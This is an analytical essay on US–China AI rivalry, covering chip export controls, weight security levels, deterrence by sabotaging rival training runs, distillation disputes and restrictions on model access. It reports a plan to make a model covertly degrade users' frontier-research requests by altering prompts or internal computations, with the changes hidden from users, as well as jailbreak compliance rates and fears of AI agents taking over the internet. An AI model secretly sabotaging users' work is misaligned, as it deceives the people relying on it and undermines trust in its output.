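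In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking bill in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The bill is now one of three on chip security that senators may attach to the annual defence act.

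The case for tracking chips has also grown stronger. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls, and SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at one of Huawei's largest sites. But a chip feature that reassures American regulators also gives Chinese buyers reason for alarm, and Foster's account will strengthen both reactions.

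### What Americans made of China's refusal

Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025 and then restricted purchases of the H200. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200 chips to China, although the Commerce Department had licensed some Chinese buyers.

Some Americans saw China's refusal of the chips as a sign of strength. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting them because it wanted semiconductor independence. This seemed to confirm the long-standing argument of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that restrictions cut American companies off from a huge market and hasten China's self-sufficiency. Chinese companies encouraged this view. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported in August 2025 that a Huawei executive had said the American limits on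 compute had largely been overcome.

The same newsletter noted that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in its latest quarter. That figure is poor evidence of Chinese confidence, because the American ban was in force for most of the quarter, which ended on 27 July.

A country may refuse a chip because it has a better one, or because it wants its own chipmakers to have customers while they learn. In Jervis's terms, the refusal is a signal that Beijing chose to send, but the indices point to a shortage. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Smugglers have moved more than a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware into China, which they would not have done without demand there. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted in Anthropic's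 paper, said the effect of getting restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge".

Americans who mistake China's chip shortage for strength can conclude either that the export controls have failed and Nvidia may as well sell to China, or that China is catching up and the United States must hurry. In December 2025, the American government decided to let Nvidia sell China a better chip than the one Beijing had been turning down.

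### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic's May paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster across its economy and army.

Anthropic contends that Chinese laboratories have the talent, data and energy to compete, but too few domestically made chips and too little money to buy more. They have kept close to American laboratories by getting restricted chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Anthropic argues that if Washington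 closed both routes, China would have to rely on its own chips. It cites a study estimating that America would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Anthropic also thinks that a bigger American lead would make AI safer. If rivals are close, it expects companies to release models before testing them properly and governments to hesitate to regulate. The paper adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects them to go best while the United States is far ahead.

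Some of the race models support this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a distant rival takes more care, and in the one by Stafford and colleagues, a moderately hostile laggard stops taking risks to catch up once it is far enough behind. Both results depend on what the laggard believes is at stake. The paper tells Americans that their "overwhelming AI advantage" will deter aggression and give them leverage over Beijing on trade and other disputes. A Chinese strategist who reads that passage learns what losing would mean, and in Stafford's model a more hostile laggard takes risks to catch up. The leader must also use its lead to work on safety, which chip rules don't require American companies to do.

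The Chinese reply was more contemptuous than frightened. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in June by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it had appeared in the month of Trump's visit to Beijing. The article accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese companies, using political power to weaken competitors and seeking help with sales abroad. It pointed to job advertisements for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and advised the company to lower its prices, which it put at dozens of times those of DeepSeek's models.

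The newspaper did not address the merits of Anthropic's proposals, including the argument about compute. Instead, it told readers that Anthropic was an expensive company afraid of cheaper ones, which gives Chinese developers a reason to feel confident rather than to panic. Because the newspaper is state-run, its coverage may not reflect what officials actually fear.

### The case against controls

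The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls grew from two poorly matched ideas. Researchers worried about AI safety proposed governing compute to prevent misuse by anyone, while American officials were looking for "choke points", technologies that a rival needs but cannot make. When the two ideas merged, a general safety proposal became a policy for holding back China.

The essay describes several harms from the controls. American and allied chip companies lose sales, which the essay estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry, and so have less to spend on research. China retaliates by restricting mineral exports. The controls also deprive Chinese civilians of benefits in medicine and climate science, even though, according to the essay, the companies building China's best models have little or no connection with its army. The essay also argues that military users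 are unlikely ever to send sensitive data to a rented computer abroad, which makes military use a weak reason to restrict remote access.

The essay's most serious objections concern safety and war. Global AI rules cannot work without China, and China has little reason to join a regime led by a country trying to slow it down. The essay quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Taiwan makes the most advanced American AI chips. If Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with those chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

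Later evidence has weakened some of these claims. Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, but its revenue from data-centre processors was still 50% higher than a year before, so the lost market had hardly crippled its research. Anthropic's account of military use of DeepSeek models contradicts the claim that the industry is purely civilian, though buying a commercial model does not prove that its maker works for the army. The controls have not ruled out all cooperation either. After the May 2026 summit, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States, while the American trade representative said that the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

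The argument that export controls could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the controls failing. The better the controls work, the more China depends on events it cannot influence, and the more it might gain by disrupting everyone's chip supply. Nobody can test this argument unless an attack happens. Supporters of the controls could reply that China's interest in Taiwan is much older than AI, and that an attack would also cut off chips that Chinese companies still rely on.

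### Do the controls speed China up?

The claim that chip controls inflame the race needs four premises:

1. China reads the controls as hostile.
2. It responds with effort that it would not otherwise have made.
3. That effort adds more to its AI than the lost chips take away.
4. The United States then tightens the controls because of it.

Chinese officials have consistently called the controls hostile. In June 2026, five months before the latest rule, the Commerce Ministry was already accusing Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). They hardly need to infer hostility, because Sullivan's speech and Anthropic's paper both state that the aim is to keep China behind. The controls therefore fit the spiral model poorly, since there is so little to misread.

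#### Effort China would not otherwise have made

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It launched a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and in 2015 the Made in China 2025 plan set targets for producing more chips at home. The fund's three rounds show how spending changed:

| Round | Size in yuan | Growth on the round before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion | – |
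| 2019 | 204 billion | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 billion | 69% |

If the third round had grown by the same 47% as the second, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan. By this crude estimate, the controls account for the remaining 44 billion yuan, or 13% of the total. Two earlier rounds give only a very rough trend, and the true effect could be larger because the 2019 round was also raised under some American pressure. Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in May 2019. Patent counts and research budgets are similarly hard to interpret because both were growing before the controls began.

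The export controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers by creating customers for them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Chinese laboratories would have little reason to put up with Huawei's chips if they could buy freely from Nvidia. Shortages gave them a reason, and Beijing added another by discouraging Nvidia purchases. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train some. Laboratories that adapt their programs to Huawei's chips also help find the bugs. Without the controls, China would probably not have made this effort on the same scale.

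#### Compute gained and compute lost

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, each far more powerful than a Huawei chip. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work on paper, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute.

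The controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's manufacturer. Chinese companies also make very little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a fast chip supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and 510,000 will need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

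*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated the power supply and the number of chips inside. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of very roughly 3% to 12%. One campus can't represent a whole country, but in a broad search they found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

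To estimate how much computing power the controls deny China, we need to know what it would have bought without them. A comparison with Nvidia's total output shows only how far behind China is. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those exports would add about 3 million H100-equivalents, 3.4 times Huawei's whole output for the year. Even if Huawei would have made no chips without the controls, China would have lost far more computing power than it gained.

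Since December 2025 China has turned down at least some H200 chips that it could have had, so part of its chip shortage in 2026 is Beijing's choice. The shortage has also not held back China's AI capabilities to the same degree. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, despite a large American advantage in compute. They fell slightly short, but the best open-weight model is now only about three months behind. Critics say this is because the shortage forced engineers to be more ingenious. Anthropic replies that discovering more efficient methods takes many experiments, which themselves need chips, and attributes much of the remaining progress to smuggling, rented computers and distillation. Both explanations could be partly right, and the November rule will help to show how much rented computers mattered.

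The answer may also change with time. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, although Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If China's chip industry no longer needed foreign machines or memory, export controls could not restrict it. How much that matters depends on when the most important AI systems arrive. Anthropic expects them by 2028, and on that timeline a policy that reduces China's compute now but strengthens its industry in the 2030s looks worthwhile. The same policy could be a mistake if the competition lasts for decades.

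#### Why Washington tightened

Morrison Foerster sees a clear but uneven long-term trend towards stricter controls since 2022. In 2025, Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, let H20 sales resume and then offered the H200. DeepSeek alarmed Americans and Huawei nearly doubled its plans that same year, which suggests that Chinese effort does not automatically lead to stricter controls.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as the latest sign of the scandal's influence on the administration. The rule was also "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its contents.

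Those provisions did respond to something Chinese companies had done. Unable to buy the best chips, the companies rented them in Malaysia and elsewhere, so Washington restricted renting and required licences for the countries involved. Similarly, Washington had changed its thresholds in 2023 after Nvidia made weaker chips that fell below them. One rule led to another in these cases, but fear played little part. Companies worked around the rules to get chips, and regulators closed the gaps because the rules were no longer working.

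SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the latest rule by training models at home and running them on computers abroad. If they train on smuggled Nvidia chips, the chip-tracking bill will look more urgent in Washington, and Beijing already opposes tracking.

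## Security hardening, closed access and secrecy

A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model could still steal one. Training occupies a huge data centre for months, but the result is a file of weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than training required. The thief could also remove the safeguards against misuse.

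Laboratories also guard what they have learned about building models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this is harder than protecting weights, which a company can lock away, because useful techniques exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can reveal one in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view.

### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) is the usual standard for protecting weights. It lists 38 distinct ways to steal them and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

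| Level | Attacker | Protection, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Thorough versions of normal company security |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and checks on those people |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Much tighter control of every route by which weights could leave |
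| 5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and heavy physical security |

Some of the strongest protections are simple. If a laboratory physically limits the connection out of its data centre to one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of data takes three months instead of two hours.

No company is known to have reached level 5. Anthropic concedes in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A proposal published by IFP, a Washington think tank, calls for a national "sprint" to level 5.

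Outsiders can see little of the lower levels, such as a company deleting spare copies of a file. The top levels are easier to notice because researchers stop publishing, job advertisements ask for security clearances, the company moves its most sensitive work to a remote site, and government agencies help to protect it. A secret weapons programme would look much the same, and Flerov inferred that one existed from the missing publications alone.

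Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is running a weapons programme. It expects to see signs of hardening 90% of the time if there is such a programme, and 30% of the time if the laboratory merely fears spies. Seeing those signs should raise its estimate to 25%. If every frontier laboratory hardened itself to the same published standard, the rival would learn almost nothing from the signs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write down requirements for security level 5, could therefore make hardening less alarming to rivals, whether or not it stops thieves.

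### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states defend themselves partly by breaking into one another's networks. Reading a hostile agency's files is often the best way to learn what it is planning. American intelligence, for example, had been inside North Korean networks for years before the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which helped Washington identify North Korea as the attacker.

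A state that finds an intruder in its networks cannot tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or only looking for warning signs. A serious cyberattack takes months of preparation, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a crisis has to break in long before. An intruder who is only looking for warning signs uses the same methods, leaves the same traces and could switch to attacking with little notice. If the state that finds the intrusion assumes the worst, it may break into more of the intruder's networks in return, possibly for equally defensive reasons.

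This puts computer networks in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive steps look alike. AI laboratories are particularly awkward targets because a government that wants to know whether a foreign laboratory is close to something dangerous might have to hack it, and the same access would let the government steal the weights or ruin a training run.

States often discover foreign spies in their networks and rarely escalate, which is some reason for calm. Washington, for example, shelved its sanctions over the Chinese intrusion into telephone networks. But those intruders were stealing conversations, and a government might react differently to finding spies in a laboratory it thought its survival depended on.

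### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat this vulnerability as useful. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Since every power can expect this, none has much reason to try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

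Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim might blame bad luck. The later steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The threat of sabotage can deter a state from seeking dominance, and better security can undo that deterrence. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth −20. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, its expected value is −8, so the state does not start. Now suppose the state improves its security, perhaps only to keep out thieves, and the rivals' chance falls to 60%. The project's expected value rises to 28.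 The state's intentions have not changed, but its rivals can no longer rely on its self-interest to hold it back.

Rivals can make the same calculation, and they may prefer to act while their chances are still 90%. A well-protected data centre, like the missile interceptors that Jervis discussed, threatens others because of what its owner could do while protected.

The effect is worse for a rival that is behind. Good security stops it from stealing the leader's work to catch up, and from looking inside to check that nothing alarming is going on. Security that keeps out hackers also doesn't protect against missiles, so a rival that had counted on quiet sabotage may have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre.

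#### The authors' answer

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that laboratories be secure enough to stop well-equipped terrorists and employees who might leak weights out of conviction, which is roughly RAND's level 3. They advise against trying for complete protection, which they think would fail, damage the companies and make sabotage more likely. Keeping out the most capable states would take years. It would also require removing many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and moving everyone else to an isolated site.

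They are also sceptical of bunkers. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Even rumours of a bunker could frighten a rival, so they suggest that states formally agree not to build bunkers, as the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They worry less about a rival superpower stealing a dangerous model than about somebody publishing it, because terrorists could use a published model forever.

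#### The critics

The nuclear comparison is the weakest part of the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, against a project that may look like any other commercial data centre. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A breakthrough may come from a better method instead of a bigger data centre, so a rival could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

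The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a superpower would fight a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. If a leader shares that doubt, MAIM does not deter him, and leaving his laboratories exposed only helps thieves.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects and to collect information on the scientists who work there. They want each side to make its readiness plain so that nobody misreads an attack. But by Buchanan's argument, a company that finds an intruder still cannot tell a spy from a saboteur. It will tighten its security, and MAIM depends on it not doing so.

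However, the case for moderate security does not depend on the whole theory. If level 5 is out of reach for years, a laboratory that visibly tries to reach it will alarm its rivals long before it can keep them out. The drawback of moderate security is that a rival may steal a frontier model and end up right behind its developer, and in most of the race models, developers take less care when the race is close.

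### Anthropic shuts out Chinese companies

A laboratory that secures its weights can still reveal much through its product. Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that were more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to hand over data, and that they could use Claude to build competing models. Zhipu responded by offering Claude's customers free use of its own models if they switched.

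Many Chinese developers got around the access restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude on Taobao and Telegram for as little as a tenth of the list price. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. That is fewer than 700 messages per account on average, so a typical account would not have stood out much from a busy programmer's.

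Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, programs that screen each request for certain topics. Requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. According to the original system card, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier models, but Anthropic would make it less effective on them, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

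In effect, Anthropic planned to secretly make its competitors' research go slightly wrong. This looks uncomfortably like the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, although it involved no hacking. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a rival to it, but researchers complained that the model also downgraded work that only resembled this.

#### Was the limit aimed at China?

*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) described the restrictions as "targeted at Chinese AI labs". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reached a similar conclusion by "reading between the lines".

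Anthropic gave several reasons. In the system card, it cited safety. It feared speeding up the whole field, especially developers without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. A spokesperson gave a more geopolitical reason to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, saying that the United States and its allies have an edge in chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own chips. The company also pointed out that its terms forbid using Claude to create competing systems, as is standard in the industry.

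All these reasons could be sincere. But they correspond to restraint, denial and ordinary business protection, and a Chinese reader cannot tell which mattered most. The safety reason would probably have been more persuasive if it had been given alone.

The loudest complaints came from Americans. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile", and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis found that the model was doing worse work for them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite policy, in which the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research but everyone else should be free to. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. It would more likely pause until somebody overtook the leader, but the policy would at least remove the suspicion that a company calls for caution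 to protect its lead.

Within two days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limits but made them visible, so users now see when a weaker model takes over or are told why a request was refused. Developers can therefore tell what the company is withholding, instead of having to suspect sabotage behind every bad answer.

A month later Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Alibaba may have distrusted Claude, but it may also have wanted to keep its code away from a foreign supplier or promote its own products.

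### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to switch off both models for everyone to comply.

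The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Reuters saw a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

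Anthropic understood that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Export lawyers doubted that the department had the authority, because customers use the models remotely and nobody exports them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

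On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the same week OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order on both Anthropic models. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. It also reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

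The order cannot have reduced Chinese companies' access much, since they were not supposed to have any, and it lasted less than three weeks. Its main effect on them was probably to show that the US government could take a commercial product away from the whole world in an evening, over its maker's objections. Chinese analysts who treat American AI companies as arms of the state gained a new argument, even though the episode began with a disagreement between the company and the government.

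### The distillation dispute

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, the developers sent requests by many routes to gain unauthorised access, bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their teams.

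China responded the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The ministry said that companies everywhere, including American ones, practise distillation, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

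Distillation is common, and developers often use it on their own models to make smaller ones. The United States was complaining about the distillation of somebody else's model through false accounts, which the ministry did not address when it defended the technique in general. But the Chinese charge of double standards is easy to understand, because Anthropic had trained Claude on copyrighted text that it scraped from the internet.

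On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, closing access should slow Chinese laboratories down. By late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) had reported that the new defences, together with the limits on renting chips abroad, were delaying flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after the defences went up, which suggests that they did not slow every laboratory. Neither case shows that being shut out made a Chinese laboratory go faster.

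### China's own restrictions

China has also been restricting foreign access to its technology. In April 2026 its state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

Then, in July, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). According to the report, the talks covered both closed and open models, including some the companies had not yet released. One source said officials had also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology.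 Nothing was settled, and any limits might apply only to future models.

At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had sketched how such rules could work. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the state would keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or bar their public release.

China has also restricted travel by some people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. By July 2026 The Straits Times was reporting that China had extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms.

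#### What Americans infer

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published that July, shows that informed outsiders can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. It imagines a Chinese model as dangerous as Mythos and considers what Beijing would do with it. The laboratory might release it. The government might give ministries and trusted companies early access, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing. Or the state might keep the model to itself, so that foreigners would hear only rumours.

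Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter, gave the head start a 65% chance and secrecy 15%. His colleague Aqib gave release and a head start 45% each, and secrecy 10%. Irene Zhang thought secrecy was most likely, at 45%. She pointed to China's nuclear and satellite programmes and the hidden industrial cities Mao built in the remote west. She argued that a model would be easier to hide, because it can run in a data centre that looks like any other and nobody outside China knows how much compute the country has.

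The absence of a Chinese Mythos will not reassure an American official who agrees with Zhang, because the official cannot tell a secret model from one that doesn't exist. Chinese openness also worries Americans. When the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, an American nonprofit, asked how the government would deal with equally dangerous Chinese models that had fewer guardrails.

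So far, little evidence supports the pessimists' forecast. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the world. President Xi praised openness in a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, though he also called for systems to warn of risks and prevent misuse. Schneider suspected that the praise was meant mainly for foreign audiences.

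### Does closure beget closure?

There is some evidence that American conduct pushed China towards closing its models. Two of the Reuters sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese interests, and the talks with companies took place in the weeks around the June order. But restricting foreigners' use of a Chinese model would not fix the flaws that Mythos could exploit. The fear of Mythos better explains why Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, demanded that China build its own. If American measures encouraged Beijing to close its models, they probably did so by setting an example of treating a frontier model as a national asset that a government should control.

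China also had its own reasons, which would have existed even if Anthropic had sold Claude freely there. The travel advice came more than a year before Mythos, and the order on Manus came two months before the limits on Fable 5. Schneider notes that Chinese laboratories need income to pay for research, and some had already begun to keep their best models closed. He adds that a security service does not want to give every dissident and criminal a first-rate hacking tool.

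Anthropic and Washington, for their part, acted against copying, jailbreaks and military use, not in response to Chinese closure. The leading Chinese laboratories were giving their weights away at the time. Anthropic excluded Chinese users, who then came in through resellers and false accounts. The company built better filters, three American agencies published a warning, and Beijing responded with a threat. As with rented chips, each step followed from the last because people got round a barrier, without anyone having to misread the other side's intentions.

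American analysts now measure the gap between American and Chinese models by downloading the Chinese models and testing them. A Chinese ban on publishing weights could force them to rely instead on leaks, satellite pictures of cooling units and spies inside Chinese laboratories.

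## Offers of restraint, and what makes them believable

Spies and satellite pictures can show roughly what a rival has built, but not what it would do if its competitor slowed down. To predict that, each side has to judge the other's offers of restraint. The most prominent offer of 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was poorly received in China.

### A slower frontier and a longer lead

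In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

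His plan had three steps. Anthropic would admit the evaluators at once, whatever its competitors did. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Then the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance.

Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei warned of "grave danger" to the world from a Chinese lead in AI and called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He expected his measures to slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) highlighted.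 He also acknowledged that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

Two days later Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought that companies gain from making AI look dangerous, because governments then treat them as strategic assets and investors value them more highly. Even Xiao Qian, who has proposed exchanges with the Americans on safety testing, said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Better translation will not remove this distrust of his motives.

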